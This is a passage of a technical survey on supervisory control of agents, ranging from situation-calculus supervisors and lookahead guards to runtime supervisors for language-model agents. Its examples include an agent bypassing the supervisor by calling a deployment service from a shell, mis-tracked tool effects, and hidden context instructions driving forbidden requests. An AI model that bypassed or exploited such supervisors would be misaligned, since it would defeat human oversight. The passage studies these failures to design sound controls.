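The theorem concerns only complete runs. On the way, the operator may still lead the agent into a dead end. Their example is an agent with the program

`a | (b; d; (c | u))`

under a specification that forbids the uncontrollable action `u`. The operator allows `b`, because the next action after it is `d`, which the supervisor can block. Once the agent has performed `b`, the operator tests `d` and blocks it, because `u` could follow. The agent now has no allowed action, but its program may not stop either. The only complete run is `a`, as the theorem requires, but an agent that starts with `b` gets stuck.

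Putting the search construct around the operator, as in `Σ(δB &Au δS)`, solves this problem by allowing an action only if the supervised agent could still finish afterwards. No complete run begins with `b`, so the search allows only `a`.

The operator follows the uncontrollable actions up to the next point where the supervisor can intervene and checks that none of them breaks the specification. The search looks beyond that point for a way to finish.

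Even together, they are not always enough. Consider a longer program in which `u` and `v` are uncontrollable and only `v` is forbidden:

`a | (b; (c | (u; d; (c | v))))`

The operator allows `b` because only `u` could follow without the supervisor's consent, and the specification would still allow `d` and `c` after `u`. The search also allows `b`, because the agent could finish with `c`. But if `u` occurs instead, `v` could follow `d`, so the operator has to block `d` and the agent is stuck.

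This program is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The complete runs under the operator are `a` and `bc`, but the maximally permissive supervisor allows only `a`. The published proof shows that an uncontrollable action after a good run of the supervised agent is still good for the specification. The proof also needs to show that the supervised agent can still finish after that action, which the agent in this program can't do.

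The operator still never blocks a run that the maximally permissive supervisor allows, which is one half of the theorem. The other half, that the operator allows only runs the supervisor allows, holds if no uncontrollable action can take the supervised agent from a good run into a dead end. In general, a correct test allows an action only if, whatever uncontrollable actions follow, the agent can still finish through actions that pass the same test.

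The finite-state computation from the previous section does this by repeating its removal steps. It first removes the state after `b, u, d`, because `v` could occur there. It then removes the state after `b, u`, because the agent can no longer continue from it, and finally the state after `b`, because `u` could lead from there to a removed state.

### Agents that learn as they act

So far, the supervisor has used the same knowledge throughout the run. *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* (Banihashemi and colleagues, 2016) extends supervision to agents that learn new facts as they run, such as a travel planner that learns whether a flight has free seats only when it asks the airline.

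They split sensing into two actions. The agent performs a query, and an event from outside then reports the answer. To find out whether a fact `P` holds, the agent executes

`QryIfP; (repValP(1) | repValP(0))`

The report `repValP(1)` is possible only if `P` is true, and `repValP(0)` only if `P` is false. The agent always knows its initial axioms and that every action so far was possible when it occurred. Once `repValP(1)` has occurred, the agent can therefore infer that `P` is true. The history of actions contains everything the agent has learned, so a supervisor with access to the history needs no separate record of sensor readings. The construction assumes that reports are always correct.

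In a single step, the agent can perform one of its own actions only if it knows both that the action is possible and what will remain of its program afterwards. An outside event can occur whenever the agent's knowledge doesn't rule it out, so before the report arrives, the agent has to account for both answers.

### When the safe action depends on an unknown fact

The 2012 definition is inadequate for such agents, as an example by Banihashemi and colleagues shows. The agent's program is

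`[P?; ((a; (c | u)) | (b; d))] | [¬P?; ((a; d) | (b; (c | u)))]`

and the specification forbids the uncontrollable action `u`. One can picture a robot in front of two corridors, exactly one of which has a wet floor. `P` means that the left corridor is the wet one. The robot enters the left corridor with `a` and the right one with `b`. In the dry corridor it crosses safely with `d`, but in the wet one it may either cross with `c` or slip, which is `u`.

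| | After entering left (`a`) | After entering right (`b`) | Run allowed by the 2012 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P` is true | `c` or `u` | `d` | `bd` |
| `P` is false | `d` | `c` or `u` | `ad` |

The 2012 definition gives the right supervisor for each value of `P`. But a supervisor without the value of `P` cannot choose between the two. If it allowed every action that either of them allows, the robot could enter the wet corridor. It can therefore allow only actions that are safe for both values of `P`. Neither `a` nor `b` is, so it has to block both.

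Banihashemi and colleagues give the result as a set that contains only the empty run. Strictly, the set should be empty, because the robot's program is not allowed to stop at the start.

With the program written this way, the robot could not take the first step even without a supervisor, because it wouldn't know whether `c | u` or `d` remained. Suppose instead that the program tests `P` only after the robot has entered a corridor, that crossing is the same action in both corridors, and that slipping is an outside event. The robot can then set off and cross without knowing `P`. As far as it knows, it may slip in either corridor, so the supervisor still has to keep it out of both.

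If the robot queries `P` before it chooses, one supervisor covers both cases. It allows exactly these two runs:

- `QryIfP, repValP(1), b, d`
- `QryIfP, repValP(0), a, d`

The supervisor cannot choose the answer, so it has to allow both reports. After the report, it knows which corridor to close. Banihashemi and colleagues compare the difference between the two definitions to that between an ordinary plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, and a conditional plan, which branches on what the agent observes.

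The query has to be part of the agent's program, because a supervisor can't add actions. If the robot can either query `P` first or enter a corridor at once, the supervisor blocks both corridors at the start, so the robot can only query `P` for the missing information.

### Actions that may or may not be controllable

The supervisor may also be unsure whether it can prevent an action. In the babysitter example, suppose the babysitter is indoors and doesn't know whether a second adult is in the garden. If there is one, that adult is holding the child's hand and can keep the child out of the mud.

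Banihashemi and colleagues treat an action as uncontrollable unless the agent's knowledge implies that it is controllable. The guarantee has to hold in every world compatible with this knowledge, including the one in which the garden is empty, so the babysitter keeps the child indoors.

This classification can change during a run. If the babysitter calls out and the other adult answers, the history then implies that `getMuddy` is controllable, so the supervisor can let the child go out. A supervisor that fixed the list of uncontrollable actions in advance would have to keep the child indoors even after the other adult answered.

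The specification can depend on unknown facts in the same way. For example, a rule might forbid the child to pick poisonous berries. Until someone identifies the berries, the supervisor can't assume the child is allowed to pick them.

### What weak online search adds

Banihashemi and colleagues also defined an online version of the supervised-execution operator. It applies the 2012 test to runs that the agent can carry out with its current knowledge, and it follows every sequence of actions not known to be controllable. Like the original operator, it can lead the agent into a dead end, so it also needs a search.

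The ordinary search construct is unsuitable for this purpose. It removes every action that does not lead to a completion, whether or not anyone can block the action. It was also not designed for agents that sense as they act. The new construct, weak online search, uses two standards:

- It allows an action known to be controllable only if the supervised agent could still finish afterwards.
- It allows any other action if the agent's own program could still finish afterwards, even if the supervised agent could not.

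The second standard takes into account that the supervisor can't control these actions. The search is weak in that it looks for one way to finish and doesn't plan a response to every event in advance. One way is enough for a controllable specification because, if an uncontrollable event takes the agent off the expected path, the specification guarantees another way to finish from there.

Banihashemi and colleagues proved that weak online search preserves all complete runs of a specification if the specification is controllable and the agent could also produce those runs on its own. Under the same conditions, the agent never reaches a dead end if at least one complete run exists. They note that neither result is guaranteed for uncontrollable specifications.

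In their example, the agent has the program

`a | (b; c; (u1 | (u2; d)))`

The actions `u1` and `u2` are uncontrollable. The specification forbids `d`, which is the only action left if `u2` occurs. According to Banihashemi and colleagues, the operator allows `b` and then blocks `c`, which leaves the agent stuck. Weak online search finds no way to finish after `b`, so it allows only `a`.

However, the operator as defined would not block `c`. It checks the sequence `b, c, u2` against each program separately, and the sequence passes both checks because the agent's program could continue with `d` and the specification could stop. The operator would block `c` only if it required both programs to be able to complete the same run, the stricter test that the travel planner also needed.

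Weak online search also fails on the counterexample to the 2012 theorem. In `a | (b; (c | (u; d; (c | v))))`, it allows `b` because the agent could finish with `c`. If `u` occurs, the search has to accept it, and the agent is stuck before `d`. The guarantee assumes that the operator's result is controllable, which is false here because an uncontrollable action leads out of that result's good runs.

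### Environments that choose freely

The 2016 work assumes that outside events never leave the agent unable to finish its own program. If the robot's program doesn't specify what to do after a fall, neither the operator nor the search accounts for the fall.

In *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Till Hofmann and Jens Claßen dropped this assumption in 2024. They divide the actions in a program into agent actions and environment actions. A policy selects a set of actions at each point, and the environment picks the one that occurs. The policy has to satisfy these conditions, among others:

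- It always includes every environment action that is possible at that point.
- It may select no action at all only if the program may stop there.

The first condition means the policy can never restrict the environment. The second rules out dead ends, including those an environment action would cause. The environment may act several times in a row before the agent gets a turn. Whatever the environment does, the run must satisfy a formula in LTLf, the temporal logic for finite runs.

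Hofmann and Claßen treat the problem as a game on a finite graph. Each state of the graph records a class of possible worlds, the effects of the actions so far, the remaining program and the part of the formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy. The algorithm picks a set of states in which the program may stop and the formula is satisfied. It then works backwards to find the states from which the agent can force the run to end in that set. If the agent cannot do this from the initial states, or from the chosen states themselves, the algorithm tries another set.

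The method still assumes that the environment eventually stops acting. Without this assumption, someone who kept putting dirty dishes in a room could prevent a cleaning robot from ever finishing.

The method also doesn't solve the problem of the unknown fact `P`. Hofmann and Claßen allow the description of the initial situation to be incomplete, but their policy may choose differently in each possible world. In the corridor example, it could select `b` if `P` is true and `a` if `P` is false, as under the 2012 definition. An agent can follow such a policy only if it can tell which class of worlds it is in. In one of their test cases, a robot moves boxes that may contain fragile objects. It may drop a box, but it can protect the contents with bubble wrap. A policy may let the robot skip the wrap whenever nothing in the box is fragile, although the robot has no action for checking this.

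The algorithm stops once it finds one policy that works, rather than trying to keep as many of the agent's options as possible.

### The price of looking ahead

The supervised-execution operator may have to examine many sequences of uncontrollable events before it allows a single action. If three such events are possible at every point, there are 59,049 sequences of ten events. For each sequence that the agent can produce, the operator also has to check that both programs could still finish, unless both are nonblocking. Even then, it has to examine the uncontrollable sequences, which may go on for ever if memory is unlimited.

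Hofmann and Claßen had to restrict the language to make their problem solvable. Formulas can count objects but use at most two variables, effects may not depend on one another in a circle, and the program may choose arguments only from a finite set. Earlier work had shown that dropping any one of these three restrictions makes even checking a program undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can handle every case.

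Even within these limits, the method takes a lot of computation. Hofmann and Claßen tested it on a laptop with two tasks. In the first, a robot collects dirty dishes from several rooms and takes them to the kitchen, while the environment may add dishes at any time. In the second, the robot moves the boxes described above.

| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 1 room, 1 dish | 2.6 seconds |
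| Dishes | 1 room, 2 dishes | 155 seconds |
| Dishes | 1 room, 3 dishes | not finished after 2 hours |
| Dishes | 2 rooms, 1 dish | 69 seconds |
| Dishes | 3 rooms, 1 dish | 31 minutes |
| Boxes | 1 box | 12 seconds |
| Boxes | 2 boxes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Boxes | 3 boxes | not finished after 4 hours |

Adding a second box increased the graph from 162 to 7,584 states, partly because the algorithm considers every order in which the robot could move the boxes, even though the order makes no difference. Hofmann and Claßen suggest detecting such symmetries in future work. All this computation happens before the agent starts, so it doesn't delay individual actions, but a change in the task may require repeating it.

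### A limited horizon

A supervisor can reduce computation by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) analyses what such a supervisor can still enforce. The paper's supervisor, called a guard, can block any step, but the system can stay in a state only if its model includes a step from that state back to itself.

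In one of their examples, a robot comes to a fork in the road. The left branch leads through two permitted stretches and then into a forbidden zone, while on the right branch the robot can drive on safely for ever. The robot cannot turn round or wait.

| Horizon | What the guard sees on the left road from the fork | Allowed at the fork | Allowed on the first stretch of the left road |
|---|---|---|---|
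| 2 steps | first stretch, second stretch | left, right | nothing |
| 3 steps | first stretch, second stretch, forbidden zone | right | the robot never gets there |

With a horizon of two steps, the left road looks harmless from the fork. Once the robot is on the first stretch, the forbidden zone falls within the horizon, and the guard blocks the only way forward. The robot is then stuck, although it has broken no rule. Looking ahead three steps from the fork avoids this.

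If the robot could wait anywhere, a horizon of one step would be enough for this rule. The guard would only have to check that the next state is permitted, because the robot could always wait there. Alechina and colleagues show this for systems that can always remain in their current state, provided that a permitted run exists from every starting point. The robot would obey the rule, but it might still wait forever at the edge of the forbidden zone and never complete its task.

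A short horizon is more dangerous when some actions are uncontrollable. Suppose the agent has the program `a | (b; u1; u2)`, and the specification forbids `u2`. A supervisor that checks only two steps ahead reaches `b` and `u1` but not `u2`, so it allows `b`. After that, it can't prevent `u2`, and the short horizon leads to a violation rather than the standstill in the fork example. A supervisor with a limited horizon should therefore at least follow each chain of uncontrollable actions to its end, as the 2012 operator does. If it has to stop before the end of a chain, it can guarantee that the specification holds only by blocking the controllable action that leads to the chain.

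The necessary horizon depends on the system. For a rule that some condition must always hold, Alechina and colleagues show that a horizon of as many steps as the system has states is enough. A path of that length must visit some state twice, so if the condition holds all along the path, the system can repeat the loop between those two visits forever without breaking the rule. Some rules need a horizon at least as long as the longest path without a repeated state. The time needed to check every path up to the horizon can grow exponentially with the horizon's length.

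Looking further ahead does not always help with rules that require something to happen eventually. In another example from the paper, a system can stay in its initial state or move to a second state, which it must reach at some point. With a horizon of one step, the guard requires the system to reach the second state in the next step, so it must move at once. With a horizon of two steps, the guard allows the system to wait because it could still move in the following step. The guard allows another wait each time for the same reason, so the system may never move. An unlimited horizon has the same effect.

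For rules about which states to avoid, the guard can use a list prepared in advance instead of the long horizon. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that finds all states from which every path leads to a violation. In the fork example, these are the forbidden zone and both stretches before it. The guard then looks one step ahead and blocks any move to a state on the list, so the robot never takes the left road. Computing the list takes time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions.

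This is the finite-state computation from the previous section, in the special case where the supervisor can block every action. Making the list is feasible only if the system has few enough states to go through them all. If the agent deals with an unlimited number of objects, or its options become known only during the run, the supervisor still has to look ahead while the agent runs.

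## When a supervisor built on a model is right about the agent

The guarantees so far concern a model of the agent. They apply to the agent itself only if the model corresponds to it closely enough. A designer who has a formal description of the agent's detailed behaviour can prove this correspondence. For running software, the correspondence depends on assumptions that engineers have to ensure hold.

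### One action that stands for a whole program

Banihashemi and colleagues introduced hierarchical supervision for agent programs in 2018. The designer describes the agent at two levels. The low level contains the individual steps. The high level is a simpler model in which each action stands for a low-level program that carries it out, and each fluent stands for a low-level condition.

The following table shows both levels for the earlier delivery example with the express shipment. L1, L2 and L3 are places between the warehouse and the café.

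| High-level action | Low-level program |
|---|---|
| route A, warehouse to L2 | road i to L1, then road a |
| route B, L2 to café | road b1 or road b2 |
| route C, warehouse to L3 | road i to L1, then road c |
| route D, L3 to café | road d |
| deliver | unload, then get a signature |
| delay (uncontrollable, only at L3) | delay by weather or delay by road maintenance |

The specification, including its ban on delays, uses only high-level terms. The high-level supervisor therefore blocks route C, which leads to L3. The only complete run left is to take route A, then route B, and then deliver.

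The low-level supervisor then works through this run one action at a time. For route A it finds only road i followed by road a. For route B it finds two roads and allows both, since this shipment travels at night, the only time b2 is open. It never examines road c or the two kinds of delay, because the high level has already excluded route C.

A computation on the low level alone would allow the same two runs, but it would also have to search road c and find both delays. The difference grows with the length of the task. If a task has ten high-level actions and the agent can carry out each in five ways, there are almost ten million low-level runs, but a supervisor that handles one action at a time has only fifty ways to check.

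### Actions that the supervisor cannot separate

Routes A and C both start on road i. This causes no problem, because the supervisor can still block road c when the agent reaches L1. Banihashemi and colleagues give an example in which the supervisor has no such second chance:

| High-level action | Low-level program |
|---|---|
| α | a; u1 |
| β | a; u2 |
| γ | b |

The supervisor can block `a` and `b` but not `u1` or `u2`. For example, `a` could be a request for human review, `u1` an approval and `u2` a rejection. The supervisor can only block the request, which prevents both answers, or allow it and accept either one. A high-level model that lists "get approved" and "get rejected" as two controllable actions wrongly implies that a supervisor can allow one and block the other.

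Labelling some high-level actions uncontrollable does not fix the model. At the low level, the supervisor can restrict the agent to γ alone, to α and β, or to all three. In a high-level model, a supervisor can restrict the agent to a set of actions only if the set contains every uncontrollable action possible at that point. The sets {γ} and {α, β} have no action in common, so no action could be uncontrollable. But then the model would also let the supervisor restrict the agent to α alone, which the low-level supervisor cannot do.

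Banihashemi and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called local controllability. It has two parts, which must hold after every high-level history and every way of carrying it out:

- The supervisor can restrict the agent's next high-level action to a given set if and only if it can restrict the agent, at the low level, to some set of runs that carry out exactly these actions.
- The supervisor can hold the agent where it is at the high level if and only if it can do so at the low level. In both cases this means that no uncontrollable action could begin.

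The delivery example meets the condition. At L3, for instance, the supervisor can block route D but not the delay, and at the low level it can block road d but not either kind of delay.

Banihashemi and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the complete runs allowed by the maximally permissive low-level supervisor, when translated into high-level actions, are exactly those allowed by the maximally permissive high-level supervisor. They also proved that refining the high-level supervisor one action at a time gives the same complete runs as computing the low-level supervisor directly, so this shortcut does not restrict the agent any further.

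The theorem also requires both levels to agree on every high-level fluent and on which high-level actions the agent can complete. Each low-level run must correspond to a single high-level run, and the agent must do nothing except carry out high-level actions. A breakdown halfway along road a is not part of any of the six actions in the table, so the theorem does not cover a van that may break down there.

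### Checking the condition

Banihashemi and colleagues left open how to verify local controllability for agent programs. Control theorists had studied the problem for finite automata since 1990, when Hao Zhong and Wonham introduced hierarchical supervision. *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, a 2008 paper by Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad, restates Zhong and Wonham's condition, which forbids "partners". Two controllable high-level events are partners if their low-level paths share a controllable step after which uncontrollable steps alone can complete at least one of them. In the review example, a designer can meet the condition by making the request its own high-level action and treating approval and rejection as uncontrollable events.

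The condition can fail when the designer is unsure which of several models is right. Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad give two models of a system that start with the same controllable step. In one model, the supervisor can then choose between two permitted outcomes, A and B. In the other, an uncontrollable step then leads to a forbidden outcome, C. Each model meets the condition on its own, but the two together do not. The high-level supervisor is meant to block C and allow A and B. At the low level, it can prevent C only by blocking the shared step, which also rules out A and B.

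Masopust (2026) states in *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* that the conditions for finite automata are easy to verify if the supervisor sees every event. If it sees only some events, the designer needs a global condition on how observations at the two levels relate, and a local one on what can follow histories that look alike. No algorithm can decide the global condition in general, even for deterministic systems. Masopust proved that an algorithm can check the local condition in polynomial time for deterministic systems, but that checking it is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic ones, so an efficient general method is unlikely. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) mentions a simpler sufficient condition, which is that every observable event also appears in the high-level model, so that the model may leave out only events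 the supervisor cannot see.

### Four assumptions about running software

Nobody has a complete formal description of a deployed language-model agent together with its tools, files and credentials. Gu and Zhu therefore link each concrete state of the running system to the model states that describe it, and state four assumptions about this link:

- **Correct starting state.** The model's initial state describes the system as it is at the start.
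- **Faithful tracking.** Whenever the supervisor admits an action or records an outside event, the updated model state describes the new concrete state. Internal steps, such as reasoning or drafting, leave the model state unchanged, and it still fits.
- **All unsafe states marked.** If the model does not list a state as forbidden, every concrete state that it describes is safe.
- **No bypass.** Every consequential action of the agent passes through the supervisor, and the supervisor receives an authentic report of every outside event.

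They prove that if these assumptions hold and the supervisor keeps the model out of all forbidden states, the running system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof follows the system step by step. The model describes the system correctly at the start. Because nothing bypasses the supervisor, each later step is an admitted action, a recorded event or an internal step, and faithful tracking keeps the description correct in all three cases. Since the supervisor keeps the model out of forbidden states, the system's actual state is safe.

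Gu and Zhu show that none of the assumptions is superfluous, by describing a failure in a system that violates only that one.

| Assumption | Failure without it | Where it has to be secured |
|---|---|---|
| Correct starting state | The model starts with an approval that no human gave | In writing the model |
| Faithful tracking | The agent deletes the production database, but the interface records the deletion of a test copy | In the interface that translates tool calls |
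| All unsafe states marked | The forbidden states do not include a leak of credentials | In writing the model |
| No bypass | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell | In the sandbox and in the broker that holds the credentials |

They consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. As a safeguard, their supervisor stops admitting actions and alerts a human if it observes an event that is impossible at that point according to the model. This reveals some tracking errors, but it does not reveal unreported events, such as the freeze described earlier.

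The theorem covers safety but not the agent's ability to finish. Faithful tracking requires every real step to have a counterpart in the model, but doesn't require every step in the model to have a real counterpart. The model may therefore include a way to finish that does not exist in reality, for example because a service is down. Hierarchical supervision avoids this problem by requiring the two levels to match in both directions.

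### When the world changes between check and action

Faithful tracking also requires that an admitted action and its entry in the supervisor's record take effect together, with no outside event in between. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when an outside event does intervene. They implemented sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database, and had another process change the data just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, but others, such as an update to an audit field, did not.

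| Check | Unsafe actions | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check before the action | 45.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the safety conditions as part of the action | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Acting without any check also led to unsafe results in five of the eleven test conditions (45.5%). The change made the action unsafe in the same number of conditions, so the separate check seems to have prevented nothing. The rate is weak evidence of how often such changes occur in practice, since the test forced each one into the gap. The other three checks ran inside the database operation and left no gap. Two of them detected only that something had changed, so they had to block many harmless actions.

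The supervisor's record should also not depend on what the agent reports. In one variant, the check compared the current version number of the data with the number the language model had written into its request. This let unsafe actions through in 4.9% of decisions across three models. The small model Phi-4-mini did worst. In 43.7% of its requests, it gave a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe action. When the surrounding software, rather than the model, kept track of the version number, no unsafe action got through.

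Tracking can also fail after the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a tool call either succeeds or fails. A call can time out after taking effect, and an agent that repeats it may perform the action twice. If a supervisor records the timeout as a failure, it may allow a second payment on an approval that the first payment already used. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended effect has occurred before retrying the call.

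### Supervising a system without a model

Liu and colleagues ask when a designer can build a supervisor without a model. Their method uses observed runs, a record of which ones reached the goal, and a list of runs known to be impossible. Many models usually fit these data, and the supervisor has to work for all of them. The controllability condition is therefore stricter, because any run the designer cannot exclude counts as possible. For any beginning `w` of an observed run that reaches the goal and meets the specification, and any uncontrollable action `u`, `wu` must either be the beginning of another such run or of the same one, or appear on the list of impossible runs.

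In their robot example, the robot has reached the goal by the runs `adf` and `bcf`, and only the disturbance `d` is uncontrollable. These runs have seven beginnings, including the empty run and the two complete runs. After `a`, `d` continues the permitted run `adf`. After each of the other six beginnings, the designer must know that `d` cannot occur. If the designer knows this, one supervisor works for every model that fits the data, and it allows exactly these two runs.

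A second data set contains the routes `acb` and `bcf`, and it fails for two reasons. Someone has observed `acd`, which leads into the danger zone. There is also no information on whether `d` can follow `a`, which alone would rule out a supervisor for both routes. Observing more routes does not necessarily help, because every new route adds points where the designer must exclude a disturbance. Knowing what cannot happen is often more useful, but that knowledge has to come from understanding the system, for example knowing that a machine produces nothing before someone switches it on.

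Other methods estimate how likely each outcome is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for shields, components that keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. A shield that treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities can be wrong. Suppose an agent has tried an action twenty times without an accident. The observed accident rate is zero, but even if the true rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in twenty tries.

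Their shield instead uses a range of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence, and assumes the worst values in that range. With the same confidence, the probability that the agent breaks the safety rule stays below a chosen limit, both during and after learning. More data narrow the range, so the shield can permit more actions. A supervisor with a correct model gives a stronger guarantee, which holds in every run.

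### How much error a supervisor tolerates

One can also keep the supervisor fixed and check which errors in the model it tolerates. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) measures robustness by the extra steps one can add to the model while keeping the supervised system safe. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to a machine that puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The supervisor lets a new part in once the buffer has released the old one. It tolerates a failure to load the machine. But if the buffer signals a release while the part stays inside, the supervisor lets another part in and the buffer overflows.

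Even this small system has more than 10³⁰ possible sets of extra steps, most of them physically impossible. Shih and colleagues therefore asked language models to list plausible faults, then used conventional computation to check which ones the supervisor tolerates. GPT-5.2 listed 18, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them even in combination.

Shih and colleagues also examined the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients overdoses, some fatal. Its control system tolerated an operator who pressed "enter" repeatedly, but not one who selected a treatment mode again before confirming. They identify this as the fault that caused the real accidents.

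The results hold only for the faults on the list, and the lists were incomplete. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 proposed 10 physically possible faults and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 60, but only 5 appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55. With the longer list, the computation did not finish within 24 hours.

A model can also contain steps that the real system lacks. A missing step creates no new runs, so it cannot break a safety rule, but it can leave the agent unable to finish. *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) calls a set of missing steps tolerable if every state still has a path to an end, and looks for the smallest sets that cut off all paths. In the delivery example, the supervised agent can still finish if it loses either road b1 or road b2, but not if it loses both. Losing road a alone also leaves it stuck at L1, whereas an unsupervised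 agent could still reach the café by roads c and d.

### Three faults with different remedies

Suppose a supervised agent has sent a company password to an outsider. The cause may be the model, the specification or the content of a permitted action, and each needs a different remedy.

The model was wrong because the interface recorded an internal message when the agent had sent the password to an external address. The rule against external messages was correct and would have applied if the record had been accurate. The remedy is to repair the tracking, since a stricter rule would not have helped.

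**The specification was incomplete.** The record correctly showed an external message after the agent had opened the password file, but no rule forbade this sequence, so a better model would not have helped. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this fault separately from outdated information. Their best check let no unsafe action through on the conditions it tested, but it missed all five hazards they added outside those conditions. A proof of correctness shows only that the supervisor enforces the rules it has, so it cannot reveal a missing rule.

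**The harm was in the content of an allowed action.** The agent was allowed to reply to customers, and it wrote the password into a reply. The model treats all replies as the same action, so the supervisor cannot distinguish this one from a harmless one. Gu and Zhu exclude such cases from their guarantee, along with a software patch that contains a hidden back door and a malicious file that a human reviewer approves. Their theorem defines a state as safe if no unauthorized action has occurred. The reply was authorized, so it did not make the state unsafe. They leave checking the content to a separate validator, which they do not analyse, and to tests and human review. The supervisor still controls how often the agent may reply and what must happen before it does.

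A designer can bring some of an action's content into the model by splitting the action in two. For example, "reply" can become "reply to a known customer" and "reply to an unknown address", and the specification can then forbid the second. But the interface has to distinguish the two before the action takes effect. Checking whether an address is known is easy, but checking whether code contains a back door is much harder.

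## Whether the supervisor that forbids least also hinders least

The maximally permissive supervisor allows the most runs, but it may not hinder a language-model agent the least. It would if a blocked action just did not occur, as control theory traditionally assumes. But a language-model agent proposes an action, receives an error if the supervisor refuses it, and then proposes again, perhaps the same action. Each proposal requires a call to the model, which takes time and costs money. Comparing the allowed runs does not account for these extra calls, because a refused proposal adds nothing to the run.

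Gu and Zhu use "intrusiveness" to mean how much a supervisor hinders the agent. They measure it by counting either refusals or calls to the model, and show that a supervisor can hinder the agent less by forbidding more actions.

### An agent that keeps asking

In their model, the agent proposes each action with a fixed probability that depends on the state. If the supervisor allows the action, the agent performs it. Otherwise the state stays the same, and the agent draws again with the same probabilities.

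In their example, an agent at the start proposes `enter`, which leads into a room, with probability `a`, and otherwise proposes `direct`, which leads straight to the goal. In the room, it proposes the forbidden action `fault` with probability `b`, and otherwise proposes `exit`, which also leads to the goal. The supervisor can block any of the four actions.

The permissive supervisor blocks only `fault`. In the room, each proposal succeeds with probability `1 − b`, so the agent needs `1/(1 − b)` calls on average to get out. It always makes one call that takes it away from the start, and it enters the room with probability `a`. The average number of calls is therefore

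`1 + a/(1 − b)`

A stricter supervisor also blocks `enter`. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes `direct`, which takes an average of

`1/(1 − a)`

calls. Both supervisors enforce the specification and always leave the agent a way to finish. The following table compares them for `a = 0.5`.

| `b` | Calls, permissive | Calls, strict | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
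| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 | 49.5 | 1 |

The permissive supervisor requires more calls whenever `b` is greater than `a`. As `b` approaches 1, the number of calls it requires grows without limit, while the strict supervisor's stays at 2. Gu and Zhu suggest that `b` could be close to 1 if an attacker has hidden repeated requests for the forbidden action in the agent's context.

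At `b = 0.6`, the strict supervisor causes fewer calls but more refusals. The route through the room takes two calls even if nothing goes wrong, so counting calls can rank the supervisors differently from counting refusals.

In any single state, the permissive supervisor is still the least intrusive, because allowing more actions makes a refusal less likely. The strict supervisor saves calls only by keeping the agent out of a state where it would waste many proposals.

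A limit on the number of calls bounds the length of a run but leaves some tasks unfinished. With a limit of ten calls, `a = 0.5` and `b = 0.9`, the agent fails to reach the goal in 19% of runs under the permissive supervisor and in 0.1% under the strict one. Some systems set much tighter limits. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer, which allows at most two retries in the same state. Under that limit, the agent in the room would propose `fault` all three times in 73% of cases.

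### When to refuse a harmless action

Let `J(s)` be the lowest average cost of finishing from state `s` that any safe, nonblocking supervisor can achieve. Let `c` be the cost of an allowed call, which is 1 when counting calls and 0 when counting only refusals. Allowing an action that leads to state `s′` costs `c + J(s′)`, while refusing it costs `1 + J(s)`. Gu and Zhu proved that the least intrusive supervisor can start from the actions that the permissive supervisor allows and keep only those for which

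`c + J(s′) ≤ 1 + J(s)`

When we count calls, this simplifies to `J(s′) ≤ J(s)`, so the agent may not move to a state from which it would need more calls to finish than from its current state. For `a = 0.5` and `b = 0.9`, the agent needs 10 calls from the room and 2 from the start, so the rule blocks `enter`.

If the two sides are equal, the rule allows the action. Suppose the agent may also read a file at the start, which leaves the state unchanged. Reading uses one call, as does a refusal, so the supervisor permits it. The rule therefore yields the most permissive of the least intrusive supervisors. The model assumes that reading the file doesn't help the agent, but a real agent might learn something that improves its next proposal.

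Gu and Zhu also apply the rule to their release agent, which must run tests and a security scan, in either order. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent request a rollout with probability `h` after the tests but before the scan. Every supervisor refuses this request because the agent has no approval yet. A supervisor can keep the agent out of this state by requiring the scan first, but this causes about 1.2 additional refusals on average because the agent sometimes proposes the tests first. Requiring the scan first is worthwhile only if `h` is greater than 43/60, or about 0.72. At `h = 0.98`, the premature requests cause about 24 additional refusals under the permissive supervisor. If the agent makes such requests equally often after either check, fixing the order gains nothing, and the rule allows either order.

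### When the estimate is wrong

The rule depends on an estimate of the agent's habits, but a wrong estimate does not affect safety, because the rule only removes actions from the set that the permissive supervisor allows.

Removing actions could still leave the agent stuck. The rule prevents this as long as the estimate gives a nonzero probability to every action the permissive supervisor allows and to every possible outside event. A supervisor that could leave the agent stuck would then have an infinite average cost, so the rule would never select it.

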